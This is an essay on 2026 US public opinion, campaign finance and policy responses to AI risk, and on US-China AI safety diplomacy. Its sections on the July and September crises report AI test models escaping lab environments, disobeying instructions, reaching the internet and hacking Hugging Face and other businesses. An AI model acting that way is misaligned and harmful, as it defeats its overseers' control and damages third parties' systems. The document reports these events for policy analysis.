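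A year later, the parties still agreed about the pace of AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from May 29 to June 1, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The gap had widened from 5 points to 22 by late September, when 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought so (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

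The second poll came from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago. It found a gap of 22 points, with margins of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans (AP-NORC, 2026), so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 28 points. The June gap was 5 points, and chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The pollsters' methods could explain some of it, because AP-NORC counted independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while YouGov reported independents separately. The dates also fit an elite cue, since AP-NORC began interviewing five days after Donald Trump called the campaign against AI a Democratic hoax.

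Changes in opinion on data centers are better documented. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, reported in July that attitudes had become more negative and more polarized in six months. Parks (2026), in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum*, reported that opposition to building them near voters' homes had risen among voters of all kinds since January. So Republicans were also turning against data centers, but more slowly than Democrats. This change was milder than the one on climate, where Republican support for environmental spending fell while Democratic support held steady.

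Republican opposition to data centers depends partly on where they would be built. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, cites a September poll by The New York Times and Siena College in which 75 percent of Democratic and 47 percent of Republican likely voters opposed building data centers to power AI. UMass Poll asked that month about building them in people's own communities (*Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction*, 2026). Republicans were opposed by 52 percent to 18, and even Trump's strongest supporters were opposed by 42 to 25.

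Republicans had not yet united behind Trump on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent weren't sure. When asked which he put first, 42 percent of Republicans said innovation and 28 percent said safety. He had been arguing loudly for building faster, so many of his voters had either missed or misread his position. Their views could therefore still change considerably as they learn where he stands.

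Arias and Bassan-Nygate's study found that Republican support for the Paris Agreement dropped 9.3 points after Trump announced that the United States would leave. A similar drop from the 54 percent of Republicans who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast would leave about 45 percent, though the analogy is loose. An experiment could test Trump's influence on Republicans' views directly by telling a random half of them what he thinks about slowing AI before asking all of them their own view. Researchers would need to run a second version with a Democratic leader's position, since Merkley and Stecula's work suggests that Republicans may react to that as well.

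Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in the fall of 2026. Likely voters in the Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42 percent to 40, within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. According to Labow, 39 percent of people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans.

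Trust in the government on AI has already become partisan. By February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. This is probably because Trump was president. A Democrat who wants strict limits may be reluctant to give his administration the power to enforce them, which makes opinion about the policy hard to separate from opinion about the president.

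### Fear of AI and fear of losing to China

Voters in the two parties differ less about the danger of AI than about what to do about it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The same share of each group, around 17 percent, thought it almost certain that AI could wipe people out. But 58 percent of Harris voters and only 44 percent of Trump voters agreed that AI was now advanced enough for developers to pause. Forty percent of Trump voters wanted companies to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

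China seems to account for much of the remaining difference between the parties. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. In an AP-NORC poll on government priorities, similar shares of each party rated keeping AI under human control and protecting workers as highly important, but Republicans cared more about competing with countries such as China.

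| Date | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| June 2026 | Being the leader in AI is important | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| September 2026 | Safety should come before innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity* | 70% | 60% | 10 |
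| September 2026 | Developers should pause* | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| September 2026 | Against building data centers to power AI | 75% | 47% | 28 |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

*Harris and Trump voters instead of Democrats and Republicans.

Most voters favor caution on AI even when pollsters mention China. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development, though most Republicans did not. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported in April 2026 that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

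Respondents give up nothing by answering these polls, and the level of support depends on the options offered. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and that 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Politico's poll, with different wording, put support for a pause at 48 percent. Campaigners who quote the combined 77 percent from Quinnipiac are citing a much looser preference than support for the treaty PauseAI wants.

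Surveys about AI weapons suggest that proposals could narrow the gap by binding other countries too. *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that 82 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to work with other nations on a treaty banning weapons that can fire without a direct human command. Republicans who worry about China have no obvious reason to dislike a treaty that would also restrict other countries. Forsberg made the nuclear freeze apply to both superpowers for the same reason. Support for a two-sided cap on training could be lower, since voters may fear weapons that choose their own targets more than large training runs. But a campaign that asks only American companies to stop invites the strongest Republican objection.

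### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors chose to work with both parties, though they had the money to make AI a partisan issue. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, mostly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favors light national rules and opposes a patchwork of state laws. It has one affiliate that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

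The group's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. The advertisements attacked him for working at Palantir, a data company that serves immigration enforcement, which is an effective charge in a Democratic primary. In Texas, the group's advertisements for a Republican candidate stressed his support for Trump. In both cases, the group campaigned on issues other than AI to influence who would write AI law.

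The method came from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections. It supported candidates of both parties with advertisements that seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. In June 2025, the Senate passed a bill the industry wanted by 68 votes to 30, which would have met the two-thirds requirement for a treaty. This kind of spending keeps an issue from dividing voters by party, but it also leaves them unaware of the issue.

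Campaigners for regulation copied the structure. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First with a super PAC for each party, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm in February 2026. AI companies were then paying for both sides of the argument. The fossil fuel industry's lobbying came to favor one party heavily. If most AI industry money went to Republicans and most money for regulation went to Democrats, candidates would have a new reason to split by party on AI.

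Before the midterms, the parties offered voters little choice on AI. By Rothschild's account, Trump wanted to build as fast as possible and other Republicans were more cautious, while Democrats called the issue urgent without agreeing on a plan. Data centers were the exception, because they are built in particular places and affect electricity bills. They featured in major races, and both parties struggled with their unpopularity, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the companies that build them had dug their own grave.

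Limits on advanced AI mattered less to most voters. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported a September survey by Navigator Research in which 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority for the president and Congress, more than double the share in December 2025. AI still ranked far behind the cost of living and jobs. Politicians could therefore learn something about voters' views on data centers from the November congressional elections, but very little about whether Americans wanted a treaty.

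### Is it worse to have one party or none?

In the United States, environmental policy became harder to pass and less stable after the issue divided voters by party. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* notes that the Senate unanimously approved four international environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s. Between 1989 and 2001, the United States signed four more that the Senate did not approve, including the Kyoto Protocol. Congress also passed fewer major environmental laws after the split, and presidents began to reverse one another's policies. Public support didn't rise either. In 1990, more than 70 percent of people in each party wanted more environmental spending, and the national figure then declined as Republican support fell.

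Heninger's comparison somewhat overstates the harm done by partisanship. Congress had passed much of the basic legislation on air and water before the split, so there was less left to do, and later proposals cost powerful industries more. A committed party can also pass a large law on its own, as Democrats did in 2022 when they passed the biggest climate spending program in American history without any Republican votes. Republicans cut back many of its tax credits in 2025, once they held the White House and both houses of Congress.

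The reviewer of Heninger's study raises the opposite danger, that without Gore neither party would have supported serious action on climate change. AI could easily end up without serious support from either party. In AP-NORC polling, about eight in ten Americans say keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, so both parties can endorse the aim and neither loses votes by doing nothing. The nuclear freeze movement also had a large majority behind it and still couldn't get voters to punish members of Congress who voted against it.

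Whether a partisan split is worse than indifference from both parties depends on what campaigners want. One party can pass a domestic AI law when it controls Congress and the presidency, so one committed party may be better than two indifferent ones. But a split would make it almost impossible to win the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs, and it would leave an executive agreement as vulnerable to a change of president as the Paris Agreement was.

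Voters' impressions of public campaigners probably add only a little to the risk that opinion on AI will divide by party. PauseAI's largest rally drew about 1,000 people, and far more Americans hear Trump's opinion of AI than see a protester. In 2023 Elmore worried that Trump might adopt the slogan "Pause AI" and turn his opponents against it. Instead he took the opposite side, prompted mostly by a public warning from people inside the AI companies. Anyone who makes AI more prominent, including a scientist who signs an open statement, makes it more likely that party leaders will have to choose a side.

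Campaigners can still influence which politicians speak first. A prominent Democrat who took up a pause would add few supporters, since most Democrats already want one, and might drive some Republicans away. A Republican could change more minds, because so many of the party's voters are worried about AI and unsure about the president's policy. One possibility is Josh Hawley, who sponsored the AI Risk Evaluation Act with a Democrat. A deal that Trump negotiated would sway Republican voters more, but Democrats who support a treaty would have to decide whether to back his.

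## What happened when crises came in 2026?

Campaigners who lobby officials and those who mobilize the public have both long expected a serious AI scare to win support that their arguments could not. PauseAI's British branch thinks an accident will draw crowds to its marches, and insiders hope frightened officials will turn to the proposals they have been sending. Three scares came in 2026, in April, July and September.

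John Kingdon based his idea of the policy window on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he tried to explain why some problems suddenly became urgent while others, just as serious, did not. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists work on their favorite proposals for years, whether or not anyone wants them. When a shock or an election opens a window, people he called policy entrepreneurs attach those proposals to whatever problem has just become urgent.

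Kingdon also found that prominent people, such as presidents and party leaders, have the most influence over which subjects reach the agenda, while civil servants, staff and academics have more influence over which solutions leaders consider. If he is right, public campaigns and quiet persuasion serve different purposes. Policy windows don't stay open long. Leaders may feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have only made a gesture. The event may drop out of the news, a sympathetic official may leave, or nobody may have a workable proposal.

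In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, rare and harmful (or a sign of worse harm to come), and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Officials usually know about a problem first and can decide how to present it, but a focusing event takes away that advantage. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed an oil spill law within seventeen months, having failed to agree on one for over a decade. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 did little visible harm, so the industry and its critics argued for years about what it had proved. Birkland found that groups who want change try to make an event look bigger, while groups content with existing policy try to make it look smaller.

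### Mythos, a summit and an order

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at hacking. That month Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Bessent came away alarmed and privately advised that the government review future models, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times story from the week of Donald Trump's trip to Beijing.

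Until then the administration had shown little interest in AI safety, at home or with China. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue Biden's AI talks with Beijing, but they hadn't seemed interested. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he said. American officials confirmed that the two sides had quietly discussed an emergency channel before the trip. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy for Biden, also traced the change to Mythos.

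Both men have an interest in seeing their old policy proved right. But a senior Trump official also told reporters that the White House wanted a channel, and the timing fits Mythos much better than it fits any protest.

The proposal predated the shock, as Kingdon would expect. Biden and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in California in 2023, and their officials met in Switzerland in 2024. That meeting went badly because the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic question and wanted to talk about export controls. But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Trump's officials could therefore revive an existing dialogue.

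According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), the May summit produced an agreement to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, had expected little more. He told ChinaTalk that the American side seemed to be pushing the subject, and that the useful work would be technical talks about how to test models for dangerous abilities. Just before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. The summit produced an agreement anyway, which is good evidence for Charbel-Raphael's view that a few people in the executive can be enough to get an issue onto the agenda.

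The same concentration of power let opponents intervene quickly. On May 21, Trump was due to sign an order on testing advanced AI models, and the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to watch. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). But the investor David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, phoned Trump to object, and Trump canceled the signing. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a person familiar with the decision said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted."

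Who else intervened is disputed. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credits Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, along with Sacks, with derailing the order, and says they found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk replied that he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Officials had believed Sacks supported the order until the night before, when he began to worry that a voluntary review could later become compulsory.

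Trump signed a similar order twelve days later. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a procedure in several steps:

1. Within 60 days, security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
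3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their defenses early.

Developers can ignore all of this, because the order rules out any compulsory license. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared officials would use it to gain wider control over AI.

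Trump's order covers hacking, the danger that had frightened the banks. It has no test for whether humans could lose control of a model and no provision for agreeing on limits with other countries. Campaigners who worry about extinction gained a government office that would examine new models only if the companies chose to share them.

### The escape at OpenAI and the employees' letter

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fits Birkland's definition better than Mythos does, because the models had caused harm and the public learned of it without a private briefing for bankers.

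About a week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day and later 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

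The signatories argued that companies may be close to automating AI development, meaning that AI would do AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. Such tools would presumably include ways to check that a rival's data centers had stopped a training run.

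Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories jointly asked for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown that summer. News coverage tended to blur this distinction. ABC11, which carried CNN's report, dropped it even from the headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some signatories did want more than the letter requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment published with the letter that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

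The escape probably drew more attention to the letter but probably didn't prompt it. The letter doesn't mention the escape, and gathering more than a thousand names across rival companies in a week would have been hard. The signatories also presented their request as building on existing work to monitor new models, which probably refers to the June order. Kingdon called this spillover, in which success on one subject makes it easier to raise a related one.

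The companies responded faster than the government. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by Washington, and Anthropic welcomed the agreement across the field. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could strengthen its defenses. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had recently called for an international standards body, with support from Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. There is no sign that the Trump administration took up the employees' request that summer.

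A skeptic could say that the letter was easy to sign, since it committed nobody to stop anything and a leading company might like a government program that would one day slow its competitors. But the experts who wrote it were the ones officials would consult about whether such tools were needed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps create common knowledge, meaning that researchers at each company know that their rivals share the worry and know that the others know it too. He also wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

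### Warnings, a backlash and another summit

By early September, AI agents from several companies had reportedly disobeyed instructions, escaped secure environments and hacked businesses. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) presents these events as the background to Xi's visit to Washington that month. Hyams sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI regulation.

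On September 11, Amodei published a three-step framework for slowing AI development to gain time to manage its risks. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its internal systems. He also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match him, and Musk agreed too. Their companies build most American frontier models.

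This offer was much more specific than the one-sentence statement that company heads signed in 2023. The companies were asking the government for permission to cooperate, and a refusal would leave each of them with a reason to carry on.

Trump's response came in several stages:

| Date | What Trump said |
|---|---|
| September 10 | Dismissed fears of extinction as he left Dallas |
| September 13 | Said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" |
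| September 14 | Called the warnings part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers |
| September 22 | Told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI |

In the September 14 post, which The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He also accused Amodei of pretending to be an angel. In the UN speech he put worries about AI safety alongside what he considers other hoaxes, including climate change, as Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, recounts. Beijing dismissed some of the warnings too, calling them "fearmongering," according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

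Two days after the UN speech, Trump welcomed Xi to the White House. On September 26 the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name reflects the leaders' agreement to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists among the results. Campaigners already use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, so the new vocabulary could make a future ban on superintelligence confusing to draft.

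Analysts who welcomed the results said that standing working groups can stop disputes from escalating. Prescott was much less impressed, citing reports that the channel might amount to phone calls between Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, and that it had lacked Trump's approval and explicit Chinese agreement. China did publicly agree to a channel in the governments' joint announcement, which answers part of his complaint, but the announcement gave no details of how the channel would work. After meeting Xi, Trump also said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, which suggests that neither leader wanted to regulate it.

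The only halt in development that month came from OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models after one of them broke out of its test environment and acted on the internet without permission. The company said it would resume with extra safeguards. No treaty, order or protest forced it to stop, and no other company had to follow.

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that in early October Trump announced a voluntary accord on AI, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, while rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety. Companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary promises, such as those they made at the Seoul summit. An accord like this may also reduce the opportunity for further action, because the president can say that he has dealt with the problem.

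Trump's language changed again in November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), but he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in either side's written statements.

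### Which approach gained

| Shock | Who acted | Whose advice is on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Bessent, then Trump | Anthropic and bank chiefs for action, Sacks against | Agreement in May to hold talks; voluntary testing order in June |
| OpenAI escape, July | AI company employees and chiefs | More than 1,100 employees | Company endorsements, but no known government commitment |
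| Escapes and warnings, September | Trump, Xi and their officials | Amodei, Altman and Musk publicly for a slowdown | Dialogue and incident channel; company accord in October; "joint guardrails" in November |

Quiet persuasion gained the most from Mythos. Treasury and security officials put AI back on the agenda with China, and the order gave them the main roles in testing. But no published account credits a campaign group with persuading Bessent. He had heard from a company that could demonstrate the danger and from banks that stood to lose money. A small charity is in neither position, so it can only supply proposals beforehand, and its influence may be impossible to trace.

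The May cancellation is the main counterexample. Sacks also used quiet persuasion, and with better access he undid weeks of work in an evening. An insider who depends on a handful of officials can lose to anyone the president prefers to listen to. A large movement might have made Sacks's telephone call less effective by giving Trump something to lose. According to a Fortune headline, much of Trump's own movement favored regulating AI. That may be one reason he signed the order in June after all, but the reports don't show what changed his mind.

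The public warnings of September probably did not create the dialogue, because plans for it already existed. The two governments had agreed in May to hold talks, and Reuters had reported that lower-level officials were planning a separate meeting on AI risks in mid-September. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) argued that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda. The warnings may still have affected AI's rank on that agenda, or persuaded the White House to announce a date and a channel instead of another promise to talk.

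The same dates are evidence against the fear that a backlash would stop cooperation. For two weeks Trump attacked the people warning about AI, but his officials continued the talks. Ronald Reagan did something similar in 1982, when he attacked the nuclear freeze while preparing to negotiate with Moscow. Trump had also dismissed extinction fears the day before Amodei's appeal, so the appeal didn't cause that view.

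The backlash could still have done harm that isn't apparent from the dates. Trump brushed aside the appeal that included Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, and perhaps Bessent could have obtained one in private if nobody had made it a public test of the president's loyalty to the industry. The word "doomers" had already helped opponents attack the May draft, which was meant to protect banks and other critical systems from hackers. This is some evidence for the insiders' complaint that loud campaigners damage proposals that have little to do with them, but it comes from one anonymous source, who also said the delay was mainly due to Trump's dislike of regulation. Trump's attacks also gave Republican voters a cue to distrust the warnings, and the gap between the parties on AI's pace was wide by late September.

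Public mobilization had clearer success in gaining members than in changing policy. PauseAI's sign-ups jumped after the September news, but few voters ranked AI among their main political priorities. Trump rejected a slowdown seven weeks before the midterm elections, apparently without fearing the electoral consequences, and he had little reason to fear a movement whose rallies were still small.

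Organizers can fairly reply that 2026 didn't test mass mobilization, because no mass movement existed. Voters' concern may also have taken effect more slowly than the news did. Trump's talk of "joint guardrails" came after the midterms, which fits Leicht's prediction that politicians would hold back until then. The timing fits several other explanations equally well, including AI systems' repeated escapes that fall and Xi's own wish to say something about human control.

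After each shock, governments adopted measures that were already available and required little sacrifice. Governments and companies had been testing models together since 2023, Biden's officials had begun a dialogue with China, and emergency hotlines date from the Cold War. Leaders who might have wanted a mutual slowdown did not have that option, because nobody could reliably check that a rival had slowed down, as the July signatories admitted. But availability alone did not ensure that a measure was adopted. Some of Trump's officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI," after the agency that approves new drugs before companies can sell them. Compulsory approval was a familiar idea with supporters inside the administration, but both versions of the order ruled it out.

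## Can either approach move the Chinese government?

A treaty limiting advanced AI would need China's signature, but campaigners can't pressure the Chinese government the way they pressure Western ones, because the Communist Party suppresses independent movements and its leaders face no competitive elections. Chinese leaders do sometimes respond to public anger. In late 2022 the government dropped most of its strict Covid controls within weeks of protests in several cities, though the virus was already spreading despite them. There is no comparable anger in China about superintelligence, and anyone who tried to mobilize it would risk arrest. Even a very successful public movement would therefore probably put pressure on only one side of the negotiation.

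### Does one-sided pressure weaken the West?

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes an argument often heard in American debates. It holds that the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. Marchers in London or Washington can do little to change what China does. Critics fear that marchers will push their own governments to stop alone, which would give China the lead.

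Public pressure might also weaken the bargaining position of a Western government that wants a deal. If Chinese leaders expect American voters to force a slowdown, they can wait for it instead of making concessions. Soviet leaders made a similar calculation about the European protests of the early 1980s and offered little while they waited.

Some Americans who deal with Beijing think it negotiates only when the United States has leverage. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs an advocacy group on AI policy, met Party advisers, laboratory directors and strategists there in 2026. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he writes that they all complained about American export controls before asking to talk about managing risk, and he concludes that the 2024 talks failed because Washington had no leverage. But the United States was already restricting chip exports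 to China in 2024. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the talks lapsed because the two governments never scheduled a second round after Trump took office. Jake Sullivan's account that Trump's team seemed uninterested also suggests that China was not the main obstacle.

Campaigners can reply that visible public demand makes a Western offer more credible. Many in Beijing suspect that talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned of this before the September summit. When Dario Amodei proposed slowing down that month, the analyst Lian Jye Su said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agree with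 US AI safety fears?*, 2026). If millions of Americans were demanding limits on those companies, the offer would look less like a trick. A president who then broke the agreement would also face political consequences at home.

American public pressure can help move the Chinese government only if the public demands a limit on both countries, as Randall Forsberg did with the nuclear freeze. Demanding that American companies stop regardless of what China does gives up a concession that American negotiators could trade for Chinese limits. Chinese officials have also seen the United States leave the Paris Agreement twice against the wishes of most Americans, so they have reason to doubt that public support will make a president keep a promise. No AI movement has yet been large enough to test whether public pressure weakens American negotiators, or whether demanding limits on both countries avoids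 that problem.

### How outsiders reached the Soviet government

The Soviet Union also suppressed independent protest, yet in 1986 an American environmental charity set up monitoring equipment near its main nuclear test site. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests, but Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet testing in August 1985 without waiting for the United States. Ronald Reagan opposed a complete ban and continued American tests.

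That October the physicist Evgeny Velikhov told an American colleague, Frank von Hippel, that Moscow would let foreigners put seismometers, which can detect underground explosions, around its test site in Kazakhstan. Velikhov was vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had known Gorbachev since they were students, according to *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025).

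Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American charity, presented a plan in Moscow on May 22, 1986. Six days later the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement to monitor nuclear test sites in both countries. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) recalls raising about $1 million in three weeks. Some members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top body, strongly objected to opening the Soviet site without getting the same in return, but the Americans moved fast and had their first monitoring station running on July 9.

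The project gave both partners something to show Congress. On August 8 Representative Edward Markey held up the first recording on the House floor. The House voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet moratorium continued, but the measure never became law. Reagan's officials told Soviet seismologists that they could visit the stations in Nevada only if they first watched an American nuclear test. Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to do this research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States.

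Soviet openness had limits too. Moscow resumed testing in February 1987 and insisted that the Americans switch off their instruments around each test, so at first the stations were down about half the time. But Velikhov used the precedent to arrange further visits. In 1987 he and the NRDC took members of Congress and reporters to a Siberian radar that violated the ABM Treaty, and three years later the Soviet government began to tear it down. In 1989 Velikhov and the NRDC arranged for scientists to measure the radiation from a real warhead on a Soviet cruiser, although the head of the Soviet weapons program objected.

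Von Hippel and his colleagues took part in these events and naturally think they mattered. In 1986, a seismologist on the project told the Los Angeles Times (*2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*) that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific motives. He was right, since the Party leadership ordered its propaganda department to publicize the monitoring. Gorbachev already wanted a test ban, and the Americans gave him a way to prove that to a foreign legislature. They probably would have failed with a leader who didn't want one.

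Protest eventually played a part as well. From 1989, thousands of people joined a movement against nuclear testing in Kazakhstan, and the test site closed in 1991. But Gorbachev's reforms had made such a movement possible.

Campaigners who cite Cold War precedents in Beijing will probably meet some resistance. When Beall mentioned that the superpowers had spent years building nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

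### Who might listen in Beijing

The closest Chinese equivalents to Velikhov are senior scientists who meet foreign colleagues. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, such as that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. These meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences, and it is just as hard to trace what the scientists later told their governments.

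Foreign campaigners also meet experts at state-approved events. In October 2026 Nicolas Miailhe of the group AI Safety Connect spoke at a governance forum in Xiong'an, near Beijing. In 澎湃新闻's interview *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), he told Chinese readers that prominent AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. He suggested that China and the United States start by jointly monitoring and responding to AI incidents.

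The most technical channel is the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models for extreme risks and has set "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous abilities. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the laboratory's results similar to Anthropic's. Chinese officials are more likely to trust a warning from their own laboratory than one from an American competitor.

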